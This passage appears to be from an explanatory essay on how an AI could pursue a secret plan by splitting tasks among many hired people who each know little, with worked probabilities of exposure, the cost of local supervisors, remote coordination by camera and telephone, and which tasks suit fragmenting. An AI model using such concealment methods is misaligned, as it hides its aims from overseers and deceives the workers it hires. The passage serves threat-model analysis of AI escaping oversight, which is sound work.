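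Using local supervisors can cancel the benefit of splitting a secret plan among many workers. In an invented example, ten workers know the whole plan and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, which gives a 40 per cent chance of exposure. Splitting their work among a hundred people with a 0.2 per cent chance each lowers that to 18 per cent. If those hundred need five local supervisors who know as much as the original ten and are as likely to report it, the chance rises to 37 per cent. The AI would have gained almost nothing, and it would have 105 people to pay and check instead of ten.

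An AI might do without the supervisors by coordinating everything through cameras and telephones. The Andon Labs agent had both, but it still scheduled too few staff for busy weekends and ordered too many scented candles. Many of its errors had little to do with distance, so better models may well be able to manage a shop remotely. A building site is harder because someone there has to move the cameras to keep them pointed at the right thing.

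Fragmenting works best for tasks that do not depend on one another. An AI that wanted photographs of 200 shop fronts could hire 200 people who never met, and one bad photograph would not spoil the rest. The method is least suited to building or running something in one place, where each person's work affects everyone else's. An AI that its owner had openly put in charge of the bottling plant would not need to divide the work this way. It could appoint an experienced site manager and tell her what the plant was for, so she could order the right pump the first time.
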